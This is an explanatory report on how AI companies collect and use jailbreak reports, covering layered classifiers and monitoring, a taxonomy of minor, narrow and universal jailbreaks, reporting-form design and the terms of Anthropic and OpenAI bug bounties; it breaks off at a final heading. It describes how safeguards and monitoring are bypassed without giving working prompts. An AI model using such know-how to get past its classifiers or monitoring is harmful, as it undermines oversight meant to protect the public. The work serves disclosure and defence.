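# Reporting Channels and Bug Bounties for Universal Jailbreaks as Evidence of AI Risk

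## What universal jailbreaks are and who reports them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Companies that run large language models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, find some jailbreaks themselves and learn of others from users who complain about an answer, researchers they pay to attack the safeguards, and people who post jailbreaks online.

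Companies use these reports to repair weaknesses, and both companies and governments treat them as evidence of how dangerous a deployed model is. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to a government order that followed a report of a single jailbreak. To repair a weakness, a company needs little more than a clear description of it. Judging a model's danger from these reports is harder, because they come only from people who had a reason to look for weaknesses and a reason to report them, while others found weaknesses and kept quiet.

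### The layers of protection

Developers assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they stack several, a strategy called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a combination of safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after deployment.

In rough outline, a prompt to a protected model first goes through a classifier, a separate AI system that blocks text it rates as harmful. If the prompt gets through, the model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down harmful requests. If the model complies, another classifier scans the answer as it is written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design tested at Anthropic in which this output classifier rescores the text after every token (a word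 or piece of a word) and can stop the answer partway through. Afterwards, staff and automated tools search stored traffic for signs of misuse, and the company can close accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the need to research and mitigate jailbreaks as the reason for keeping that model's customer data for 30 days. Developers can also restrict who may use a capability at all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its model GPT-6 Astra.

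A jailbreak has to get past all the live layers of defense at once. A prompt that gets past the model but trips the output classifier yields little or nothing, and one that gets past both may still be found in the logs a day later. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95% with classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 95% figure is more useful for comparing the two set-ups than for predicting how well a determined attacker would do, because a person who adapts to each refusal is harder to stop than a fixed set of attempts.

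Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably innocent. The company calls this range the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users experience the margin as pointless refusals. The margin also means that some reported jailbreaks are real but unblock nothing dangerous.

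### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The same post on Fable 5 sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. Suppose, for example, that a bakery wants its chatbot to keep the bakery's recipes secret and, as a precaution, has also set it to refuse general questions about baking.

- A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin. A customer coaxes the bot into explaining why dough has to rest, which any cookbook explains.
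- A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific thing that the safeguards really exist to protect. A customer hits on a wording that produces the recipe for the lemon cake, and the wording fails for everything else in the shop.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks the whole class. A customer has a technique that produces whichever recipe he asks for.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how widely a technique must work. Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and to draw out highly detailed, specific information. A technique that does this for chemistry but not for hacking is still universal within chemistry. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the page for the company's standing offer of payment, defines the term more loosely, as a technique that works across a wide range of prompts and scenarios. A technique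 that works on six questions out of ten might meet this definition but not the stricter one. Two companies' counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore comparable only if they define the term the same way.

Breadth matters because the worst misuse takes many steps. Someone without training who wants to make a dangerous substance has to acquire materials, process them, scale up and so on, and needs a correct answer at each point where he is stuck. Suppose a task has 20 such points and a jailbreak works on each question independently with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the attacker gets all 20 answers about one time in a million. At 95% he gets them about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. This calculation is crude, since a real attacker can retry, skip what he already knows or look elsewhere. But retries leave more traces for monitoring, and a non-expert often can't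 tell a wrong answer from a right one, which is why Sharma and colleagues list reliability as a condition for serious help alongside breadth and detail. Anthropic made the same point about cyberattacks in July 2026, saying that where harm depends on several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

This argument is weaker where a single answer can cause the harm. A narrow jailbreak that yields a previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software could be worse than a broad one that yields textbook material, because the vulnerability is valuable by itself. So universality is a good proxy for danger in biology and chemistry, but a rougher one in cybersecurity.

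Accounts differ on how common universal jailbreaks are. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5, though it had earlier said that some would likely be discovered eventually. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Both test safeguards and have reported jailbreaks to companies, so they have firsthand knowledge of the problem and a stake in how companies treat such reports. The two claims concern different models and possibly different definitions, so both could be true.

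### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Reports should use different terms for a jailbreak that nobody has misused and an attack that has taken place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have caused harm. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first word, while security professionals use the second, mostly for threats to software.

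A jailbreak is thus a flaw as soon as it works. If a criminal uses it to build malware that shuts down a hospital, that is an incident. On a literal reading of the definition, a student who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun and then closes the window has also caused an incident, because he violated a policy, even though he did no harm. Anyone who publishes incident numbers has to decide whether to count such harmless cases, because they could easily outnumber the rest.

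### What carries over from software security

Much of the practice around jailbreak reports comes from software. Software companies have long run bug bounties, which are standing or time-limited offers to pay outsiders for flaws that meet published conditions. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and helped decide when to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) think the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software.

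The analogy with software bugs is weakest when it comes to repair. An engineer can usually find the faulty code, change it and confirm that the attack now fails every time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes vulnerabilities in machine learning as often harder to identify precisely than software bugs, yet sometimes easy to exploit. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned from data, so there is no faulty line to change. The developer can retrain a classifier or the model and measure how often the technique still works. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique from the June report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more innocent coding requests than before. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages apply only to the prompts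 tested, and a reworded attack may succeed more often.

People disagree about how much this difference matters. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, which would make each report useful far beyond the one prompt it describes.

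### Five sources of evidence

A company can learn about jailbreaks from five sources. In the table below, "red teaming" means staff or hired experts trying to make a system fail so they can learn how it fails.

| Source | Who speaks | What they see | What moves them to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Ordinary users of the product | One answer in their own conversation | Annoyance, alarm, a wish to help |
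| Bug bounties | Outside researchers, often after an application | The protected model and the test questions in scope | Pay |
| Commissioned red teaming | Hired firms, government institutes, staff | Models and safeguards before or around release, sometimes unfinished ones | A contract or an official mandate |
| Monitoring | The company's own analysts | Real traffic, as far as detection tools flag it | Enforcing the company's rules |
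| Public posts | Hobbyists, researchers, people seeking attention | Whatever they chose to try | Curiosity, fun, concern, recognition |

Each source is limited in a different way. Users who report harmful text seldom know what caused it. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the "thumbs-down" button in Google's product, they found no way to describe a method rather than a particular response. Red teamers may study a system that no customer ever used, so a weakness they find may be absent from the version on sale. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of their classifiers.

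Monitoring is the only source that covers people who would never choose to report what they found. But a successful jailbreak has already got past the live classifiers, and later analysis may miss it for similar reasons. Bounties can help because attacks from known participants give analysts cases where they know what they should have caught. Anthropic lists testing whether its monitoring systems detect vulnerabilities among the aims of its bounty programme.

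Public posts are the fastest reports and the least checked. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found that their motives included curiosity, fun, concern and the social credit of a popular post. One participant recalled that about 100,000 people had seen their post. A post can earn that credit whether or not its claim is correct. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

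### What lies behind a count of reports

Suppose a company received twelve valid jailbreak reports last year and its competitor received two. It would be natural to call the competitor's model safer. But the number of reports depends on how many flaws exist, how many people look for them, and how many of those who find one tell the company. As a rough formula,

$$R \approx N \times f \times t$$

where $R$ is the number of reports, $N$ the number of flaws, $f$ the average number of people who find each flaw, and $t$ the share of finders who tell. With invented numbers: the first company has 10 flaws, each found by two people on average, and 60% of them write in, which makes 12 reports. The competitor has 40 flaws, but few people search (0.25 finders per flaw) and only 20% of finders report, which makes 2. The competitor has four times as many flaws and a sixth of the reports. The company observes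 only $R$, and it can't work back to $N$ without some estimate of $f$ and $t$. Even $N$ falls short of risk, since it gives a minor jailbreak the same weight as a universal one.

Evidence from software suggests that the number of bugs found depends heavily on how much searching is done. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for companies, and found that discovered bugs rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers taking part. This is a correlation, and programmes with more bugs to find may attract more researchers. The study also found that researchers tend to move on to newly launched programmes, so a falling bug count may mean either that repairs worked or that researchers have left.

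Money also affects how people search. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, by up to 200% for the most serious bugs. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the programme then received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase of roughly 37%. They don't claim to have proved that the higher rewards caused the overall rise, but the evidence is better for the increase in high-value bugs. The rise doesn't show that Google's software got worse. It came from veterans turning to more valuable targets and a small number of very productive researchers joining, rather than from a larger number of newcomers. The number of researchers is therefore a poor proxy for $f$, because their skill and hours matter more.

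Very many people have at least tried to get past a chatbot's refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in 2024. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and a quarter of these regular users, or roughly 9% of adults, had tried to get an answer that the bot had refused, often from curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. Most were presumably not skilled attackers, and the survey counted failed attempts as well as successful ones.

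The share of people who report the jailbreaks they find varies at least as much. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. A company without a channel can expect few reports, however vulnerable its model is. Where channels exist, people may not know about them. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted were unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Others know about the channels but don't use them, because the bounty's confidentiality terms would stop them from ever publishing their findings.

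Some finders are also more likely to stay silent than others. A criminal with a working universal jailbreak has a strong reason not to report it, because a report would end its usefulness to him. So $t$ is probably close to zero for the finders who matter most to the risk, whereas a hobbyist who stays quiet about a minor jailbreak does the company little harm.

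## Setting up a reporting path for harmful outputs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products work well together, and it recommends a mixture that gives off a poisonous gas. The user notices and wants to tell the company. Whether the company learns anything useful depends on which button the user finds, which categories the form offers, how much of the conversation the report includes, and who reads it.

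### From the click to a decision

In ChatGPT, the user taps the thumbs-down icon under the answer, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows some further prompts. OpenAI also has a web form for reports and separate routes for shared conversations, GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), advertisements and forum posts. Someone who opens a link to another person's conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. In a user's own conversation, the safety option sits behind the thumbs-down, which makes more sense for the man with the cleaning products than for someone whose jailbreak has just given him the answer he asked for.

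The next step is sorting. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automatic tools that include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones. Staff may then review what the tools or users have flagged. For possible violence, OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewers can dismiss the case, escalate it or find an offence that warrants a ban.

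The company can then warn a user, limit or close an account, stop someone from sharing a conversation, hide a GPT, remove a forum post or block a search result. Nearly all of these actions target a person or something a person published. They suit a case where one user shares something vile with others. In the cleaning-products case, nobody has misbehaved and the model needs fixing. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported content and apply filters, but the stated aim is to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. Anyone who sets up a reporting path should therefore have reviewers decide separately whether a user broke the rules and whether the model or its safeguards need repair. For a jailbreak report, both will often be true.

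The last step is to reply to the reporter. OpenAI says it will tell reporters whether it took enforcement action "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for finishing a review, and OpenAI promises to follow up only if it needs or has more information. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* sets the same target and adds that the company will acknowledge complaints about its compliance with that law.

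The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested the web form in September 2025 for *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst individually. Two weeks later, OpenAI had sent one reply, which didn't identify the report it concerned. The test used one account on one day, and OpenAI may have read the reports without replying, but the reporter can't know whether it did. Including a case number in an automatic acknowledgement would take very little work and let the reporter add details later.

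### Telling bad answers from dangerous ones

Most complaints about a chatbot concern answers that are wrong, low-effort or badly written. If reports of dangerous answers arrive through the same path, the company has to search through many routine complaints to find the few urgent ones. The table compares ChatGPT's reporting route with those described in Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* and Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*. Google's office software, Workspace, has a separate row because Google built a different reporting path for it.

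| Product | How a user reports a dangerous answer | Separate from an ordinary complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Thumbs down, then "Safety or Legal concern", or the web form | Partly: same button, separate category |
| Claude | Email to a safety address, or a form for content that breaks policy or law | Yes: the thumbs-down is for unhelpful answers |
| Gemini app | "Bad response", then the reason "Offensive / Unsafe" | Partly: same button, and the reason is optional |
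| Gemini in Workspace | "Report" | Yes: "Bad suggestion" is for general feedback |
| Mistral AI | A form for content that is harmful, illegal or against its policy | Yes |

Claude's separation is the clearest but requires the most work, because the user has to leave the conversation and write an email "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". Few ordinary users will do that, and those who do are probably more careful than average. Anthropic has a separate form for universal jailbreaks, but it covers only techniques that draw out information about biological threats. Somebody with a universal jailbreak for hacking would presumably have to use the general address. Anthropic says its bounty, which is also separate, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

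By contrast, reporting in the Gemini app takes a few seconds, but many users will skip the optional reason, and their reports then look like any other complaint. People with school accounts, and those with work accounts that include Gemini Advanced, can't add text or attach content.

Even a clear category may be too broad. "Offensive / Unsafe" covers both a tasteless joke and the poisonous gas, and "Safety or Legal concern" could also cover a copyright dispute. Asking one more question, such as whether following the answer could hurt someone, would identify many of the urgent reports.

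The category a reporter chooses may also be wrong. OpenAI's European figures for 2025 are counted by the category the reporter selected, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that reviewers sometimes found a different violation or none. A company should store the reporter's category and the reviewer's in separate fields so that it can measure how often the two differ.

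### What goes along with the click

Reviewers usually need the whole conversation, because a jailbreak can be spread over many turns and the last answer may make sense only in light of earlier ones. Google attaches the associated conversation to feedback on Gemini, including uploaded files and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. In Workspace, a report includes the documents and emails that Gemini used as context. Mistral AI has reporters grant it a worldwide right to access the input and output for as long as the relevant intellectual property rights last. Anthropic says that submitting feedback on Claude counts as permission to use the conversation for training.

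Including the whole conversation in a report helps reviewers but reduces the user's privacy. A man who discussed his divorce for an hour before asking about cleaning products would have to share that discussion too, and some people in his position won't file a report. Letting users trim the conversation would help them, but they may remove the turns that explain the failure. A reasonable compromise is to allow trimming, show users what the company will receive, and record whether they cut anything.

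### What Google Play and European law require

Google's app store makes some of these choices mandatory. Under its rules, an app that generates content with AI must let users flag offensive content to the developer without leaving the app. Google applies this to chatbots where conversation is a central feature and to tools that generate images or video. Google says the aim is to ensure that developers incorporate user feedback. But a developer could apparently comply with a single "flag" button, with no category for dangerous instructions and no record of the model version, so the rule does little to ensure the quality of reports.

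The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry or organise other people's content. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the form the company offers under Article 16 for reporting illegal content. Users can contest certain moderation decisions under Article 20, and the company has to publish regular figures on reports and its responses. The published handling times can be misleading because, for some broad categories, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians without weighting by volume. If a category had three subcategories, with 1,000 reports at a median of 1 hour, 3 reports at 50 hours and 2 reports at 60 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours, even though the company dealt with about half of all reports within an hour.

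The obligations are about to grow because the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA at the end of August 2026, a first for an AI chatbot. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months from the decision to comply. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that ChatGPT had passed 120 million EU users in late 2025. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the half-year to September 2026.

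For jailbreaks, the main weakness of the DSA route is its focus on illegal content. Bad advice about cleaning products is probably not illegal in itself, and the same may be true of many answers that a jailbreak unlocks. If a company builds its reporting path around legal categories, these reports won't clearly fit any of them.

### How existing forms compare

The FLARE-AI study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the best comparison of reporting forms so far. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems: two run by OpenAI, one each by Anthropic and Google, and eight by security bodies, incident databases and other organisations. They recorded how each system works and which of about 30 kinds of information it collects. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people at AI developers.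 They found five design problems.

- People can't easily find the right channel or learn its rules. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organisations.
- The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends content violations elsewhere.
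- Forms range from 7 fields, in OpenAI's bounty form on the platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in one run by the American non-profit MITRE. Most collect the model's name but not the version or the product through which the reporter used it.
- Companies seldom pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw in several models has to fill in several forms.
- Hardly any system tells reporters what to do with material that is illegal to possess.

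The 12 systems collect different amounts of information partly because they serve different purposes. MITRE records attacks in detail so that others can study them, while a bounty form only has to start a conversation with a researcher. The survey covers forms, not the thumbs-down buttons that most people see. OpenAI's content-reporting web form is the closest of the 12 to a reporting path for ordinary users. It collects 8 kinds of information, the fewest of any system surveyed, and offers neither anonymity nor a route to public disclosure.

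### The FLARE-AI form

Longpre and colleagues designed their own eight-step form around these problems. The first step has three yes/no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused yet would count as a vulnerability.

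In the second step, the reporter names the affected system and can give contact details. The next steps cover details such as the type of impact, a description, evidence and plans for publication, and the form shows only the questions that fit the reporter's earlier answers. In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the report in a machine-readable format and chooses who should get it. The form preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on the report's content. Six fields are required, and the full path has up to 30.

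The first version had one scale for severity. During the consultation, researchers objected that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in a single conversation and still do serious damage across millions, so the final version has one scale for harm to individuals and another for harm to society. Coordinators also found the phrase "real-world incident" confusing, so the team replaced it with a question about whether harm has already occurred.

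There is little evidence yet on how well the form works. Security researchers tested early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing terms and missing options they pointed out. These fixes improved the form, but they don't show that more people will report or that companies will sort reports faster, which the team lists as questions for future research. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the form on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, when it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is CERT/CC, where experts review the reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In the team's comparison, the form covers 22 kinds of information against 21 for the runner-up, but the team chose the criteria.

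### Few questions or enough detail

In the consultation, security researchers, who send reports, warned that long forms would put people off, while companies, which read the reports, wanted more detail. A form with 53 fields will deter most people who have just seen something alarming, but a report containing only "it told me something dangerous" is nearly useless.

Much of the detail matters because reviewers have to reproduce the output. Language models are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. If the harmful answer appears with probability $p$, a reviewer who tries $n$ times sees it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For an answer that appears one time in 20, five attempts give a 23% chance of seeing it, and reaching 95% takes 59. A reviewer who doesn't know this may close a true report after five attempts. Reviewers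 may also test the wrong system. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor.

A usable report therefore contains at least:

- the full conversation, with any uploaded files
- the model, version and mode, and the product through which the reporter used it
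- the time, and the country if local law matters
- how often the reporter tried and how often the harmful answer appeared
- what he expected to get instead
- whether he has published the flaw or told anyone else about it.

A company can fill in the first three items itself when the report comes from a button in its own product. An earlier proposal, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), included fields that the system completes automatically on submission. Only the last three items require the reporter's help, and an ordinary user could skip them. So keeping the form short loses much less detail inside a product than on a separate website. The problem remains serious for people who use a model through another company's software, which lacks the developer's button. Letting them copy a link or session number into the form would help, and several developers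 asked Longpre and colleagues for something similar.

Even a short form should include the question about publication. If a working jailbreak is already on social media, the company has hours rather than weeks to respond. Recipients called this information critical, yet only the CERT/CC form and the form for Google's vulnerability programme include the question.

### Anonymity and follow-up

Anonymity matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary complaints, because a person who reports one has usually broken the company's rules to find it. The consultation showed that a field labelled "Policy violations" in an early version of FLARE-AI sounded like an admission of wrongdoing, so the team changed it to "Potential policy violations". A promise not to punish people for honest reports would address their fear of punishment more directly than a new label.

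Without contact details, though, the reviewer can't ask for the missing prompt, agree on a publication date, or tell whether ten reports came from ten people or one. Feedback on Google's Gemini is partly anonymous. Users have to sign in to send it, but Google keeps reviewed feedback, disconnected from their accounts, for up to three years. For another of its AI products, Google removes the link to the account before reviewers see the material. Removing the link protects users from curious staff, but probably makes it hard for a reviewer to write back.

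FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help. A company could also give every reporter a case number and a page where they can read the reviewer's questions without giving their name. The reviewer and the reporter could then follow up with each other, as long as the reporter checks the page.

### Material that reporters must not send

Child sexual abuse material, real or generated, needs separate treatment because possession can be a crime regardless of intent. A researcher who saves an image to prove that a safeguard failed may be breaking the law, and may break it again by emailing the image. A report button inside the product is probably safer, since the reporter doesn't have to make his own copy. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

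Child-safety experts recommended two tracks. Reporters send the evidence to a body authorized to receive it, such as the American child-protection centre NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Separately, they can file a cleaned report that names the model and states that the problem occurred, but contains no images or prompts. Some experts wanted to exclude free text from this report. They also pointed out that reporters may choose a label such as "harms to children" or "human rights" instead of a sexual category, so the warning has to appear under all of these. Developers asked for a second check at submission, where reporters confirm that they have attached nothing illegal.

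FLARE-AI is stricter. If a reporter answers yes when asked about such material, the form directs them to the authorities and accepts no standard report. This removes the risk of passing on illegal files, but the developer may never hear about the flaw through this channel, and a count of zero in its records doesn't show that no such flaws were found. A company that runs its own path can keep the cleaned report and at least learn which model failed. Its legal duties to notify authorities are a separate matter.

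Instructions for weapons or malware raise a milder version of the problem. The reviewer often needs to see them, but every copy adds risk, and a database of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally by default, but a company has to store them somewhere and should limit who can open the full text.

### How faults in the path show up in the data

Some design mistakes leave recognisable signs in the records. Each sign below is a reason to look more closely, but it can also have an innocent explanation.

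| Fault in the path | What the company would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The safety category is optional | Many complaints without a reason, and a number marked "unsafe" that rises and falls with all complaints |
| The list of models has no "unknown" option | Suspiciously many reports about the best-known model or the first one on the list |
| Reports contain only the last answer | Many reports that reviewers close because they can't reproduce them |
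| Nobody merges near-identical reports | A jump after a popular post, with slightly different versions of one prompt |
| Reporters get no reply | People who send the same complaint again, or never send a second one |
| The channel is hard to find | Jailbreaks on social media with no matching report |

A search for exact copies will miss near-identical reports that should be merged. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that small changes to a prompt could flood a system with duplicates, and suggested comparing reports by meaning. The company should still record how many duplicates it receives, because 500 people with the same jailbreak are a different problem from one person with it.

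When reports omit the model version, a company may be unable to tell whether a new model is safer than the old one. This problem is easy to overlook because each report looks fine by itself. Suppose a company releases a new model in June, keeps the old one available, and receives 100 valid reports of harmful answers that month. Of these, 40 name the old model, 20 name the new one and 40 name neither. The new model could account for 20 to 60 of the reports, and the old one for the remaining 40 to 80. If the two models get equal use, the new one might be anywhere from four times safer to 50% worse. Collecting more reports wouldn't narrow that range if the same share omitted the version.

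## Designing a bounty for universal jailbreaks

In a bounty, the company decides beforehand what people should attack, what counts as a success and what it will pay, whereas a user report starts with an answer that somebody happened to see. The result of a bounty therefore depends on those decisions as well as on the safeguards. If nobody wins, the safeguards may have held, the standard for success may have been too high, or the right people may never have applied.

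### The programmes so far

Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks on 8 August 2024, with a top reward of $15,000 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a second round, which ended in May 2025, and its standing programme now pays up to $35,000.

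OpenAI's bounties cover biology, and at first also covered chemistry. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered two later models. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced these one-off rounds with a standing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

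| Terms of | Company and target | What an entrant has to do | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic: safeguards not yet in use | Get answers to a set number of harmful questions (CBRN, hacking) | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Find a universal jailbreak for CBRN topics | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Answer ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt | $25,000, first winner only |
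| September 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | The same, without setting off moderation | $25,000, first winner only |
| March 2026 | Anthropic: live classifiers on its latest model | Get detailed answers to a secret set of biology questions | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| April 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Answer five biology questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation | $25,000, first winner only |
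| July 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | Submit a potential jailbreak for hacking | None announced |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and later models | Defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

The companies' public bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers problems such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that hijacks somebody else's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks. Quinn puts its top award at $7,500. OpenAI had given its reason in 2023, when it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Similarly, the 2026 rules accept a problem only if a clear set of steps would address it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks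 from its public bounty for software and asks people to report them by email instead, and Google's vulnerability programme directs reports of harmful content elsewhere.

OpenAI's reason doesn't explain why it pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, which is no easier to fix. The volume of reports is probably a better explanation. A public offer for every jailbreak would attract many reports of rude jokes and easily found facts, both of which OpenAI lists as examples of what it won't pay for. But the exclusion leaves a gap for someone who finds a universal jailbreak that gets ChatGPT to help with hacking. He can't use the private programme, which covers biology, and would need an exception in the public one. OpenAI considers exceptions case by case for flaws with a direct path to harm and a discrete fix.

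### Which harm

Anthropic's first round covered hacking and CBRN weapons, the second only CBRN weapons, and the standing programme only biological threats. A narrower scope makes the questions easier to write and the answers easier to grade. It also limits what the result proves. If nobody wins a biology prize, the company has learned little about whether the same model will help someone write ransomware.

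Hacking is harder to test because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four classes. Ransomware is prohibited. Writing code that exploits a vulnerability is classed as high-risk dual use, because security professionals do it every day and the harm depends on who asks and with whose permission. A grader who sees only the finished exploit can't tell whether the request was harmful.

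The company could restrict its test to requests with almost no defensive use. It could also test for vulnerabilities that only its own model can find, since Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding those but allows much of the routine work. In the case that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak had unlocked very little. Because such questions go out of date, whoever runs a cyber bounty should try them on widely available models before each round and replace any that those models can answer.

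### Which model and which product

In its first two rounds, Anthropic had people attack safeguards it hadn't released. This gave the company time to fix weaknesses before a criminal could use them, but the results were for a system that may have changed before release. In the standing programme, participants get a free "model alias", a separate name under which they can reach Anthropic's most advanced model and its live classifiers, so their results are much better evidence about the product on sale.

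When Anthropic releases a new model, the model behind the alias changes, so a year's count of successful attacks mixes several systems unless someone records the model version with each attempt. Participants have permission to attack, so they presumably keep their accounts however often they try. A criminal whose account gets closed after 50 attempts might never find a jailbreak that took 5,000 attempts through the alias.

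A bounty's results also depend on which product it covers. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.5 round to Codex Desktop, its coding app. ChatGPT may surround the same model with different safeguards, so results from Codex don't establish how well ChatGPT would resist a universal jailbreak. OpenAI promised to tell researchers in its standing programme about future changes in scope. Outsiders would need the same information to know which model a result is about.

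### The secret questions

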